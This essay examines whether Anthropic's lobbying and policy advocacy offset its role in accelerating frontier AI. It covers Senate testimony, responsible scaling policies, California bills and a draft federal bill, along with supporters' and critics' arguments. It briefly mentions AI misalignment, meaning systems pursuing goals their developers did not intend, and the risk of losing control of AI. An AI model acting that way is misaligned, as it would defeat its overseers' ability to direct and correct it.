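# Does Anthropic's policy advocacy make up for its contribution to AI capabilities?

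## Anthropic, the charge of acceleration, and the policy reply

Anthropic is an American company that develops and sells the Claude family of AI models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it in 2021 with his sister Daniela Amodei and other former employees of OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems while warning governments that such systems could cause catastrophes, and many people find the two hard to reconcile. One defence is that lawmakers listen to a leading developer more than they would to an outsider, and that the developer can use this access to win better rules. The strength of that defence depends on which rules Anthropic has sought, which it has helped to get, and how far those make up for what the company adds to AI capabilities.

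### The company and its founding premise

In 2019, while still at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders developed "scaling laws", which show that AI models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic's strategy essay *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes GPT-3 as arguably the first modern large language model. The founders later said they left OpenAI because they wanted safety to have higher priority as the models grew, and doubted that its leadership would give it that priority. One of them, Jack Clark, had run OpenAI's policy work, so from the start Anthropic had someone who knew how to work with governments.

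Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It makes money by selling access to Claude. Individuals buy subscriptions, and businesses that build Claude into their own software pay according to how much they use it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) put the company's value at $60 billion in May 2025. According to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and released two new models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

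All this makes Anthropic a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic has proposed its own legal test for which developers to regulate. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), federal rules would apply only to makers of very large models that either bring in over $500 million a year from their AI business or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

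Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it was founded on the beliefs that AI could matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. The founders concluded that people worried about the technology should build it, which is far from obvious. They admitted that this put them in "a difficult trade-off". They had to avoid a situation in which safety research "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", but too much caution would leave the most safety-minded researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

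Anthropic said that, as a precaution, it generally did not publish research that makes models more capable. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and begun deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. On the morning of Amodei's first big Senate appearance, in July 2023, Axios (2023) still described Anthropic as "known for being slow and careful to deploy the technology".

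In the same essay, Anthropic described three kinds of possible future. In optimistic ones, existing safety techniques largely suffice; in intermediate ones, catastrophe is plausible but hard work can prevent it; and in pessimistic ones, nobody can make very advanced AI safe. Anthropic promised that if the evidence pointed to a pessimistic future, its role would be "to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can channel collective effort" towards preventing dangerous AI. If the future looked nearly pessimistic, that effort might include halting AI progress while safety research caught up. Since the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should act as if it might be in such a world until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. It gave no measurable test for deciding when to raise the alarm, which leaves a good deal to the company's judgment.

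### The charge and the replies to it

Critics accuse Anthropic of accelerating AI, a technology the company itself calls dangerous. Acceleration means bringing forward the date of more capable AI, whether through a company's own models or through their effect on rivals and investors. Some critics also accuse Anthropic of a lack of candour. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier of AI capabilities.

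Amodei (2026) concedes part of the charge, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's example has more influence on other companies when Anthropic leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field." So the two sides disagree about how large the acceleration is and about what Anthropic does that might outweigh it.

Anthropic's best-known reply is that safety research requires developing large models. It argued in 2023 that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method behaves as models grow. One method that needs a large model is Constitutional AI, the company's technique of training a model to follow written principles. On this view, buying access to somebody else's model would not be enough, because researchers can look inside or retrain a model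 only if they developed it.

The policy reply is that being a frontier developer gives a company access to lawmakers and officials, and that Anthropic uses this access to get rules that make the whole industry safer. Evidence for this reply does not support the research reply, or vice versa, because either could succeed without the other. If Anthropic's researchers made a great safety discovery and every rival adopted it, the research reply would succeed without any new law. The policy reply could succeed if Anthropic's lobbying secured a strong testing law, even if the company's own safety techniques had failed.

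Amodei also speaks of a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's good practices because they are embarrassed not to or see an advantage in doing so. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. This approach influences competitors through the market for staff and customers, without legislation. His account of why he founded the company includes both this approach and public advocacy for guardrails, among other elements.

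The policy reply is, strictly, a claim about an offset, meaning a benefit that an actor brings about to cancel a harm or risk it causes. Both the benefit and the harm have to be measured against what would have happened without the actor. Amodei accepts this standard. He says the aim was a world that faces less danger from AI than it would "if we didn't exist". A good law that would have passed anyway therefore doesn't count as a benefit from Anthropic, and releasing a model adds little harm if a rival would have released it the same week.

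The policy reply barely appears in the 2023 essay. In *Anthropic*, his notes on that essay, Matuschak complained that it doesn't discuss incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face enormous ones to accelerate. He also asked how the company would relate to governments. The essay's only answer is a promise to sound the alarm and a few lines on helping policymakers. Amodei gave a fuller answer in Washington four months after the essay was published.

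### What Amodei asked the Senate for in July 2023

Amodei appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) asked, if the risks are so severe, "why even develop the technology at all?" He answered that the benefits would be profound if developers could control the risks, and that American restraint would hand the technology to adversaries. He also said that work at the frontier put Anthropic in a strong position to develop safety techniques and "to see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today". This last answer combines the research reply with the beginnings of the policy reply.

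He based his warning on how quickly AI systems were becoming more powerful. He measured a system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling yearly. Together, these amount to roughly a sixfold to twentyfold increase in power every year. He therefore advised lawmakers to write policy for the technology of two or three years ahead.

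He also presented findings from a six-month study, by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts, of whether AI models could help someone cause harm with biology by supplying the difficult steps that textbooks and search engines leave out. The models available then could supply some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He said there was a substantial risk that models could supply all of them within two or three years unless developers put safeguards in place.

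Amodei's testimony appears to be an example of the policy reply, since a frontier company was telling senators something it had learned from its own models. But frontier developers were evidently not the only people who could testify to senators. Amodei noted that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that sells no frontier model, had raised similar concerns in Senate testimony that March. The other two witnesses at Amodei's hearing, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, were professors.

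He asked that new models be required to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" at regular checkpoints during training and again before release. He noted that Anthropic and other companies had just promised the White House to do this kind of testing voluntarily, and said that legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and requiring a pass before deployment. He acknowledged "a real possibility" that such standards would substantially slow AI development, and said this "may be a necessary outcome". He also wanted the government to secure the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on company servers, and to fund research on how to measure AI risks.

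Amodei's testimony is a useful benchmark because it is specific and he gave it early, before his company faced any particular bill that might bind it. But he suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the overseer, a federal body that develops measurements and has no power to keep a product off the market, so he left open who would stop a model that failed. He also did not discuss penalties or what should happen to state laws.

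Amodei gives a different account of this period in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026. He explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody could say exactly what form the risks would take. Laws written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, so Anthropic settled on transparency, meaning that developers should disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. In his view, the time for compulsory tests and a government power to block releases came only now that the risks had plainly arrived. This partly matches his July 2023 Senate testimony, in which he conceded that the science of testing was in its infancy. But he also told senators then that a law could require models to pass tests before deployment, which is a much stronger requirement than disclosure.

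### Company policies, state laws and federal laws

Two months after the hearing, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, which links the company's safety measures to the capabilities of its models. Like the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs, the policy calls for stricter security and safeguards against misuse when tests show that a model has reached a more dangerous level of ability. Anthropic had announced the plan in March as a commitment to develop models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. Unlike a law, an RSP binds only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it.

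Much of the lawmaking on AI has happened in California, where most of the leading American developers have their headquarters. At the end of November 2026, Stanton (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had "largely stalled". A California bill whose number begins with "SB" starts in the state Senate, where committees hold hearings and may amend it before the full Senate votes. The bill then goes through the same stages in the Assembly, and the Senate must agree to any changes the Assembly makes. Throughout this process, companies and campaign groups send letters of support or opposition. The letters often name amendments that would change the sender's position, and lobbyists can alter what a bill does through these requests.

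The finished text then goes to the governor, who cannot edit it. He can sign it, let it become law without his signature, or veto it. Two thirds of each house can vote to override a veto, but California's legislators have not done so for more than forty years, so in practice a vetoed proposal has to start again as a new bill.

Congress can also override state laws, because valid federal law prevails over state law under the US Constitution. This is called preemption, and its extent depends on the wording of the federal law. Floor preemption overrides only weaker state laws, much as the federal minimum wage allows a state to set a higher one. Other forms override stronger state laws as well. Congress can also preempt state laws without setting a federal standard. The moratorium that House Republicans wrote into President Trump's budget bill in 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing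 most AI laws for ten years without replacing them. Since then, the main federal attempts at preemption have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute.

Anthropic's own requests show how much a federal law's effect on state rules depends on how it is written. The draft federal bill it circulated in the autumn of 2026 would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. On 30 November Amodei asked instead for federal minimums that states could exceed, according to InfoCom's Greek news story *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*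 (2026).

Any federal bill Anthropic hopes to get from the Congress that sits from January 2027 will need a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats. An override takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member votes, and Trump has vowed to veto the Democrats' bills, according to AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Export controls, the government's limits on selling specified goods abroad, can change faster because the Commerce Department can tighten or loosen them by rule or by licence, without a vote in Congress.

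### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. |
| 1 July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | The Trump administration agrees to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May it has approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, with none yet shipped (Lau and colleagues). |
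| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes its Advanced AI Framework, a proposal for federal law on frontier models. |
| September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower and more closely watched development. |
| October 2026 | Politico obtains the draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress. |
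| 30 November 2026 | Amodei publishes a second pacing essay, with five principles for legislation. |

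## The case that a seat at the policy table justifies building frontier models

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had studied AI risk for years, and joined Anthropic in 2025. He explained his reasons that July in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. A former colleague of his, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave his own reasons for the same move a few months later. Neither man set out a complete argument from access to lawmakers, but their remarks and those of a few others supply what such an argument needs:

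1. Other companies would build frontier AI without Anthropic. In Karnofsky's words, "someone is going to build it."
2. Lawmakers listen to the companies that build it. Karnofsky says a company has "a certain voice" in policy that others lack.
3. A developer that backs a rule refutes the claim that the rule is unworkable. If Anthropic can test its models and still grow, Amodei told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, "the other large companies in the space can do that as well."
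4. Anthropic uses its standing to seek better rules than its rivals seek. It can be hard to tell where many AI companies will stand on safety, said the California state senator Scott Wiener, but "Never Anthropic."
5. The gain exceeds the harm of taking part. Carlsmith pictures the industry with and without Anthropic, and feels "worse in the no-Anthropic case."

Under premise 1, Anthropic can do only limited harm by building models. Premises 2 to 4 explain where the benefit comes from, and premise 5 compares the harm with the benefit. The argument works only if Anthropic is easy to replace as a builder and hard to replace as a lobbyist. Those could both be true, because rivals may have the engineers and investors to fill Anthropic's place in the market but not want to lobby for the same laws.

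### Advocacy alone, or advocacy among other things

Some people who follow AI safety have seen policy influence as the whole point of Anthropic. On that view, the company's advocacy would have to make up for all the harm by itself. A weaker claim is that advocacy is one benefit among several, alongside safety research, evidence about how models behave, and a good example to other companies. That claim could hold even if Anthropic had a poor record in legislatures, but bad lobbying would still count against the company.

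Karnofsky makes the weak claim. He told 80,000 Hours about three ways a frontier company can reduce risk: making safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt, pressing them to compete on responsibility, and informing the world about what AI systems do. When the host, Rob Wiblin, later asked whether a list of such benefits was missing anything, Karnofsky said policy mattered too and that he had been "lumping it in" with the others.

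Carlsmith also makes the weak claim. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world because frontier companies are well placed to take certain "good and important actions". He lists about eight in a footnote, including advocating for the right regulations and pauses. Amodei also presents advocacy as one of several reasons for the company's existence. KQED recalled that his co-founder Jack Clark called SB 1047 "a promising first step", but praising a bill isn't the same as claiming that doing so justifies building models.

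### Whether someone else would build it

Many people worried about AI see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would like the whole industry to slow down but none dares to slow down alone. On that view, a company that joins the race is part of the problem. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he accepts this reasoning for something like littering, where everyone gains if people who think alike all refrain, but not for AI, because he thinks too many companies don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may accept a chance of disaster for a chance of enormous success. He expects that if Anthropic announced it was stopping, its rivals would be delighted, since they would have better odds of winning and an easier time hiring.

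Karnofsky then imagined that everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies. Progress would slow slightly, he said, because fewer talented people would be working on capabilities, but the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slowdown itself, but he thinks the overall result would be bad. He therefore concedes that safety-minded developers speed AI up somewhat, so his version of premise 1 implies that Anthropic's harm is small but not zero.

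Carlsmith relies on this premise much more heavily. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, and he doesn't think medical or economic benefits justify that risk given how little anyone knows about making such systems safe. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is that somebody else may build it anyway. He adds that people can easily abuse this reasoning, for instance if they just want to be "part of the action."

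Carlsmith would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until the science of safety is radically better, with coordination and enforcement to ensure this. A company that relies on premise 1, that others would go ahead anyway, therefore ought to help make it false where it can. Anthropic could no longer rely on that premise if a treaty stopped every developer, and Carlsmith thinks the company should be ready to support the right efforts of this kind.

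### Why lawmakers might listen

Karnofsky's main argument for premise 2, which he gave to 80,000 Hours, is that companies have an advantage because politicians often want to know how a rule will affect the economy and powerful interests. He thought nonprofits had their own advantage, because politicians see them as more neutral and public-spirited. On this account, a company's voice is useful because it differs from a nonprofit's, even if it isn't more persuasive in general.

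A frontier developer can also claim expertise, as Amodei did in 2023 when he told senators what Anthropic had learned from testing whether models could help with biological weapons. Karnofsky expects any dramatic change in political will to come from new evidence, such as research that might create a scientific consensus about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend, or a real incident that might make the danger concrete. He thinks such evidence matters far more than people making more statements. A company with powerful and popular models is well placed to find it.

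Both men treat credibility as something a company can use up. Carlsmith writes that if Anthropic's position in the industry makes its warnings about misalignment unusually credible, it should use its "crying danger" points wisely. Karnofsky gives the example of licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release certain models. People in AI safety were briefly very excited about the idea. He thinks that if Anthropic had promoted it, no licensing regime would have followed and the company would have lost a great deal of credibility and future influence. This is a sensible account of lobbying, but it makes premise 2 hard to test, because Anthropic could be said to use its access well whether it makes a bold request or tactfully stays silent.

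Money is another route to influence. A company with large revenues can hire lobbyists and fund election campaigns on a scale that few charities can match, and some of Anthropic's rivals already do. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes the journalist Teddy Schleifer's report that Meta put $65 million into politics for the 2026 midterm elections, then withdrew $25 million. Supporters of regulation need funds to counter such spending. But this part of the defence depends on the same commercial success that critics blame for speeding up AI. Carlsmith doesn't include political spending among the good actions he lists.

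### How a company's practice can become law

Companies that dislike a safety bill can say that nobody could comply with it and stay competitive. A legislator may have no easy way to check this, especially if the whole industry agrees. If a competitor backs the bill, the legislator has a reason to doubt the claim.

KQED reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was the first large AI company to support SB 53, which large business and technology groups still opposed. The bill would require the biggest developers to disclose their written plans for testing models and preventing catastrophic harm, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. KQED judged that the endorsement could help the bill pass and might help convince Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, to sign it. Amodei argued that Anthropic had managed to test for dangerous behaviour "while being a profitable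 and fast-growing company."

His argument works well for rules that Anthropic already follows, such as transparency about risks and testing, which he called "something that Anthropic actually already does." It is weaker for stricter rules, because a company's voluntary good conduct can't show how the industry would fare if, say, an official had the power to halt a model.

Amodei's Race to the Top is a way to expand the safety measures that companies already use. In the first stage, as Karnofsky described it to 80,000 Hours, someone at the company has an idea for reducing a risk. The staff try it, find that it breaks or costs more than they expected, and fix the faults until it is cheap. He cited Constitutional Classifiers, which make it much harder for users to trick a model into giving forbidden help. If competitors then copy the measure, much of the industry may have adopted it by the time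 a legislature considers requiring it.

Wiblin objected that the most reckless developer might decide the outcome, however careful the others were. Karnofsky agreed that this would largely be true if only Anthropic adopted its measures, but he hopes that other companies will adopt them or that regulators will require them. He also doubts that a careless minority would normally defeat a careful majority that has most of the resources, though he accepts that biological weapons might be an exception. A law, unlike the Race to the Top, also binds companies that feel no pressure to imitate Anthropic.

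Responsible scaling policies are an example of company practice serving as a model for law. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with the researcher Paul Christiano and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He wanted the policies to make companies prepare safeguards sooner and to give regulators a prototype, though not a text to copy straight into law. Under METR's original materials, a company could go ahead without adequate safeguards if its competitors were doing the same, provided it was open about the situation and met certain other criteria.

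Two years later, Karnofsky saw "some significant good and some significant bad" in the results of the policies. He thought some companies had made unreasonable commitments, and he was surprised that people treated revisions as a betrayal. These faults don't refute the idea, since a prototype is partly meant to expose them. But lawmakers can learn little about whether companies could operate under a rule they can't loosen from a policy they can loosen when competitors press ahead.

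Karnofsky sees no way to get the risk from AI really low unless government plays an important role, but he thinks people who want safer AI focus too much on government and not enough on companies. He compared AI with farm animal welfare, where campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy persuaded food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. By his rough estimate, companies have kept at least half of those promises. In government, by contrast, "every line of every law is going to get fought over." At Anthropic, he is most excited about making safety measures cheap enough for other companies to adopt, which is another reason to think he holds the weak claim.

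### Whether Anthropic asks for better rules

Anthropic's supporters can point to two episodes in 2025. Albergotti reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the House Republicans' moratorium on state AI laws while most technology chief executives were trying to win the Trump administration's favour. According to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*, Amodei wrote in the *New York Times* that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and asked for a federal transparency standard instead. Three months later, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, it said it would have preferred federal rules, but AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

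Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, responded to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 by calling the company "a courageous and steadfast champion for innovating safely and responsibly". He said it had shown that a company could lead on both responsible practices and product performance. His praise carries some weight because he had some cause for complaint after Anthropic's response to SB 1047, about which Amodei admitted to KQED that the company had "mixed feelings". But Wiener was speaking on the day of the endorsement, with only until that Friday to get SB 53 through both houses, so he had reason not to criticise an ally. He was also judging the company's conduct, and didn't address whether good conduct makes up for building frontier models.

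Carlsmith and Karnofsky, the two who argue for Anthropic at length, are more guarded about its lobbying. Carlsmith wrote that he didn't know the details, but that he might well have pushed harder for regulation and been more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. When Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that Anthropic tends to advocate mild, cheap and uncontroversial policies, Karnofsky mostly declined to give a view because he wasn't on the policy team. So neither vouches for premise 4, and access to lawmakers is worth little unless that premise is true.

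This argument became harder to defend after Politico obtained Anthropic's draft federal bill in October 2026. A company spokesperson, quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, replied that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models." It would also require frontier developers to test those models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation.

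Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave a longer defence, which thezvi quotes to attack it. Cimino explained that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's June framework written as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic would ultimately like. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass an AI law that didn't also constrain regulation, so a company that wanted to advance the discussion had to address their concerns. He promised to revise the language on state laws, and agreed that the standard for blocking a model mustn't be so high that the government never uses the power. He also pointed to additions made after the summer's safety incidents, such as a provision letting a court halt a company's internal use of a dangerous model.

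Cimino's account illustrates premise 2, since policymakers wanted a text and Anthropic supplied one. It gives weaker support to premise 4, because the need to compromise may explain why a bill is weak but doesn't show that the bill is better than what rivals would accept.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, offered a more independent defence, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", according to The Straits Times. His fuller comments, reproduced by the critic thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer. Bullock preferred the draft's provisions on auditors' access to information, but thought the draft significantly weaker on the powers to write new rules and to order an emergency shutdown.

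He also suggested that somebody who takes safety seriously might accept those weaknesses because a president could abuse such powers against an AI company he disliked. Anthropic has some reason for that fear. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Still, Bullock thought that new bills should go further than FRONTIER because political momentum had shifted so far towards safety. His verdict supports premise 4 as worded, because it compares Anthropic with its rivals, but he is much less impressed when he compares the draft with a bill already before Congress. Like Cimino, he was defending a bill, and neither man argued that it justified building frontier models.

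### Whether the gain exceeds the harm

Carlsmith weighs his list of good actions against Anthropic's marginal role in speeding up AI, intensifying the race and contributing to risky development. He judges the good to be larger in expectation, but is "less sure than I'd like to be." He warns that any comparison with a world without Anthropic must include what its staff would be doing instead, since some of them might be strengthening a nonprofit or a government.

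Both men have conflicts of interest. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, and acknowledged that a salary and shares could distort his views. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Wiblin estimated the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and told listeners to examine his arguments instead of trusting him.

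Carlsmith is also wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic taking good actions at a significant cost to its commercial success. This matters for lobbying because the strictest rules would probably cost a frontier developer a lot. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for the advocacy that might do the most good.

Both men can also imagine Anthropic stopping. Asked what he would do if he ran an AI company and couldn't tell whether its model was dangerous, Karnofsky said he would want to know how the world would react to a pause. A pause might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh and keep racing. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race unilaterally, perhaps to work entirely on advocacy or on safety research that it gives away. He evidently believes its advocacy could still be worth something after it stopped building frontier models,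 which is awkward for anyone who thinks it must keep building them to be heard.

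## The case that it does not

Anthropic's critics give conflicting reasons for rejecting the argument that its policy advocacy makes up for its contribution to AI capabilities. AI safety campaigners say the company asks lawmakers for too little. Others say no company can stay at the frontier and keep lobbying against its own business, whatever its founders believe. Some technology investors, and officials close to them, say Anthropic asks for too much in order to shut out competitors.

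### Whether Anthropic asks for too little

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety, argued at length in November 2025 that Anthropic's advocacy was weak. He compared Amodei's Senate testimony in July 2023, that models should have to pass tests during training and before release, with the company's position once legislators were considering bills. By 2025 Amodei was asking for laws "narrowly focused on transparency". Samin pointed out that such laws would leave out the audits Amodei had recommended and would not even require companies to follow their own safety policies. He also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill SB 1047 and of misdescribing New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models.

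If Samin is right, the policy reply is weaker than if Anthropic had achieved little, which would only have left its contribution to acceleration without an offset. Weakening a good bill would be a second harm, and Anthropic would have done it with the access it gained by building frontier models.

Doubts about regulation may also do more damage when they come from a frontier developer than from an ordinary lobbyist. Anthropic undercuts rivals who call a rule unworkable when it backs the rule, but it presumably helps them when it calls the rule premature, because legislators hear that even the careful company objects. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, complains that the company's warnings about overregulation would make politicians less willing to consider policies that are likely to become necessary. The post adds that Anthropic had recently joined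 TechNet, a trade group that opposed SB 1047.

Samin argues more broadly that nobody should trust Anthropic to behave well under pressure unless its governance changes. Much of his evidence comes from documents that anyone can compare. In the October 2023 RSP, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions dropped the promise and, according to Samin, neither an announcement nor the changelog mentioned the removal. In May 2025, a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed the security standard for that model. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

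Samin also described severance agreements that forbade departing staff to criticise Anthropic or to reveal that they had agreed not to. Neel Nanda, a former employee, confirmed that his agreement was explicit on this point. Samin wants staff to consider what would explain all these things together, and to press for stronger oversight. He doubts that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, has much real power.

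The main reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that about two thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares. Ngo agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things", but thought the post mixed what Samin knew with what he inferred. One of his examples was Samin's claim that Anthropic is now about as focused on commercial products as OpenAI. Both companies sell products, but they might differ greatly in how they divide their staff, computing power and executives' time, and a reader can't tell whether Samin had looked into that. Ngo also said that leaders of AI companies sometimes have to change their minds, so a new policy that differs from an old statement isn't necessarily evidence of deceit.

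Ngo also objected that Samin had set no standard, leaving readers unsure whether "untrustworthy" meant worse than other AI companies, companies in general, or people in general. Ngo suggested treating the post roughly as a collection of links and discarding most of the narrative. In reply, Samin asked which passages were unfair and said that a simple description of a complicated organisation can still be accurate.

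Ngo's criticism seriously weakens Samin's overall verdict, but it has little bearing on the dated changes to the RSP. The policy reply can be judged against Amodei's own 2023 testimony or against the conduct of other developers. Anthropic's requests up to 2025 fall well short of the testimony, but the company looks better when compared with its rivals, which Samin concedes performed "much worse" over SB 1047. He attributes the difference to Anthropic's need to keep a good image among its own staff. That may be true, but the motive doesn't change how much a letter of support helps a bill. It matters more for predicting what Anthropic will do next time.

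Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' conduct, compared the companies' public positions in September 2025:

| Issue | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Neutral on the final version | Opposed | Opposed unless amended | Opposed; formally registered "concerns" |
| SB 53 | Supported | Opposed | No position listed | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature |
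| Federal preemption of state AI laws | Opposed | Supported | Supported, alongside a light federal framework | Supported |
| European Union's AI Act, rules on advanced models | Not among the companies caught lobbying against them | Lobbied against | Lobbied against | Lobbied against |

Anthropic does best on every row. Stein-Perlman judged its recommendations better for safety than those of other companies, because it sometimes asked for transparency standards, government capacity to test models and government help with security. But he also concluded that Anthropic "basically opposes regulation that goes beyond transparency". His own impression was that SB 53 and the RAISE Act were too weak to make much difference, although he deferred to experts who thought them substantially good. So on his account, Anthropic's advocacy was the best in the industry, but the regulation it supported might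 make little difference. His description of Anthropic's position is now out of date, because in June 2026 Amodei endorsed mandatory testing and giving the government power to block releases.

Stein-Perlman relied on public information, but added that he thought the companies were even more hostile to regulation in private. Several critics make the same claim, based almost entirely on what unnamed people told them. In a forum thread about Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, one commenter said they had heard it from a few people in Washington and the EU. The commenter had tried to put on record who said what at which meeting, but the sources declined. Samin reports, also without names, that Anthropic's representatives privately told European policymakers that they opposed government-required scaling policies, using the same talking points as OpenAI. The Nation (2024) quoted a researcher at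 an unnamed top company who said safety colleagues there seemed "annoyed with the Anthropic letter", which suggests that some people inside the industry were unhappy too.

Several similar reports provide some evidence, and people who attend private meetings have good reasons to stay anonymous. But an outsider can't tell whether the sources are independent, or whether they heard outright opposition or an argument about drafting. These reports are too weak to outweigh the public positions in the table.

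### Whether a developer's policy work is just lobbying

A critic could accept that everyone at Anthropic is sincere and still expect its advocacy to fail. A 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI companies' role in their own governance argues that staying at the frontier takes enormous computing power, which only the big technology companies and a few large investors can pay for. They are unlikely to put billions into a developer that might leave a finished model unreleased for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous one. A developer that resists this pressure therefore loses its backers and falls behind, leaving only developers that behave like profit-maximisers at the frontier.

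One of the essay's examples is the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within hours, Microsoft had come close to taking most of the company's computing power and staff, and the board's formal authority counted for little.

This can happen even when a policy team acts in good faith. Executives can veto a proposal that would hurt the product, or deny the work money and staff. Employees may also stop suggesting such proposals to protect their salaries, shares and chance of influencing the company later. In most industries, people call the result corporate lobbying and expect campaigners to oppose it. In AI, safety advocates often take jobs on company policy teams, and according to the essay, company proposals therefore get much less scrutiny than they would elsewhere.

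The essay also argues against Karnofsky's hope that responsible scaling policies could serve as prototypes for law. It contends that a legislature would do better to write the law from scratch, because a company's policy contains the mechanisms the company liked, which may be ones it can evade or that suit its technical strengths.

The essay makes an exception for technical safety research. Customers want AI that is reliable and follows instructions, so a developer often gains commercially from making its models safer. Its commercial interests conflict with safety when an outside power would compel it to do something. If that's right, Anthropic can still defend its capabilities work by pointing to its safety research, but not to its policy advocacy. That would be a problem for anyone who thinks access to lawmakers is the main reason for Anthropic to exist.

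Jack Clark, who runs Anthropic's policy work, has conceded part of this, saying that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours". Sigal Samuel quoted him in an August 2024 Vox article that compared AI developers to social media companies, which made voluntary promises about safety and then fought attempts to turn those promises into law. She thought investors' demand for large profits put Anthropic under the same pressures as OpenAI.

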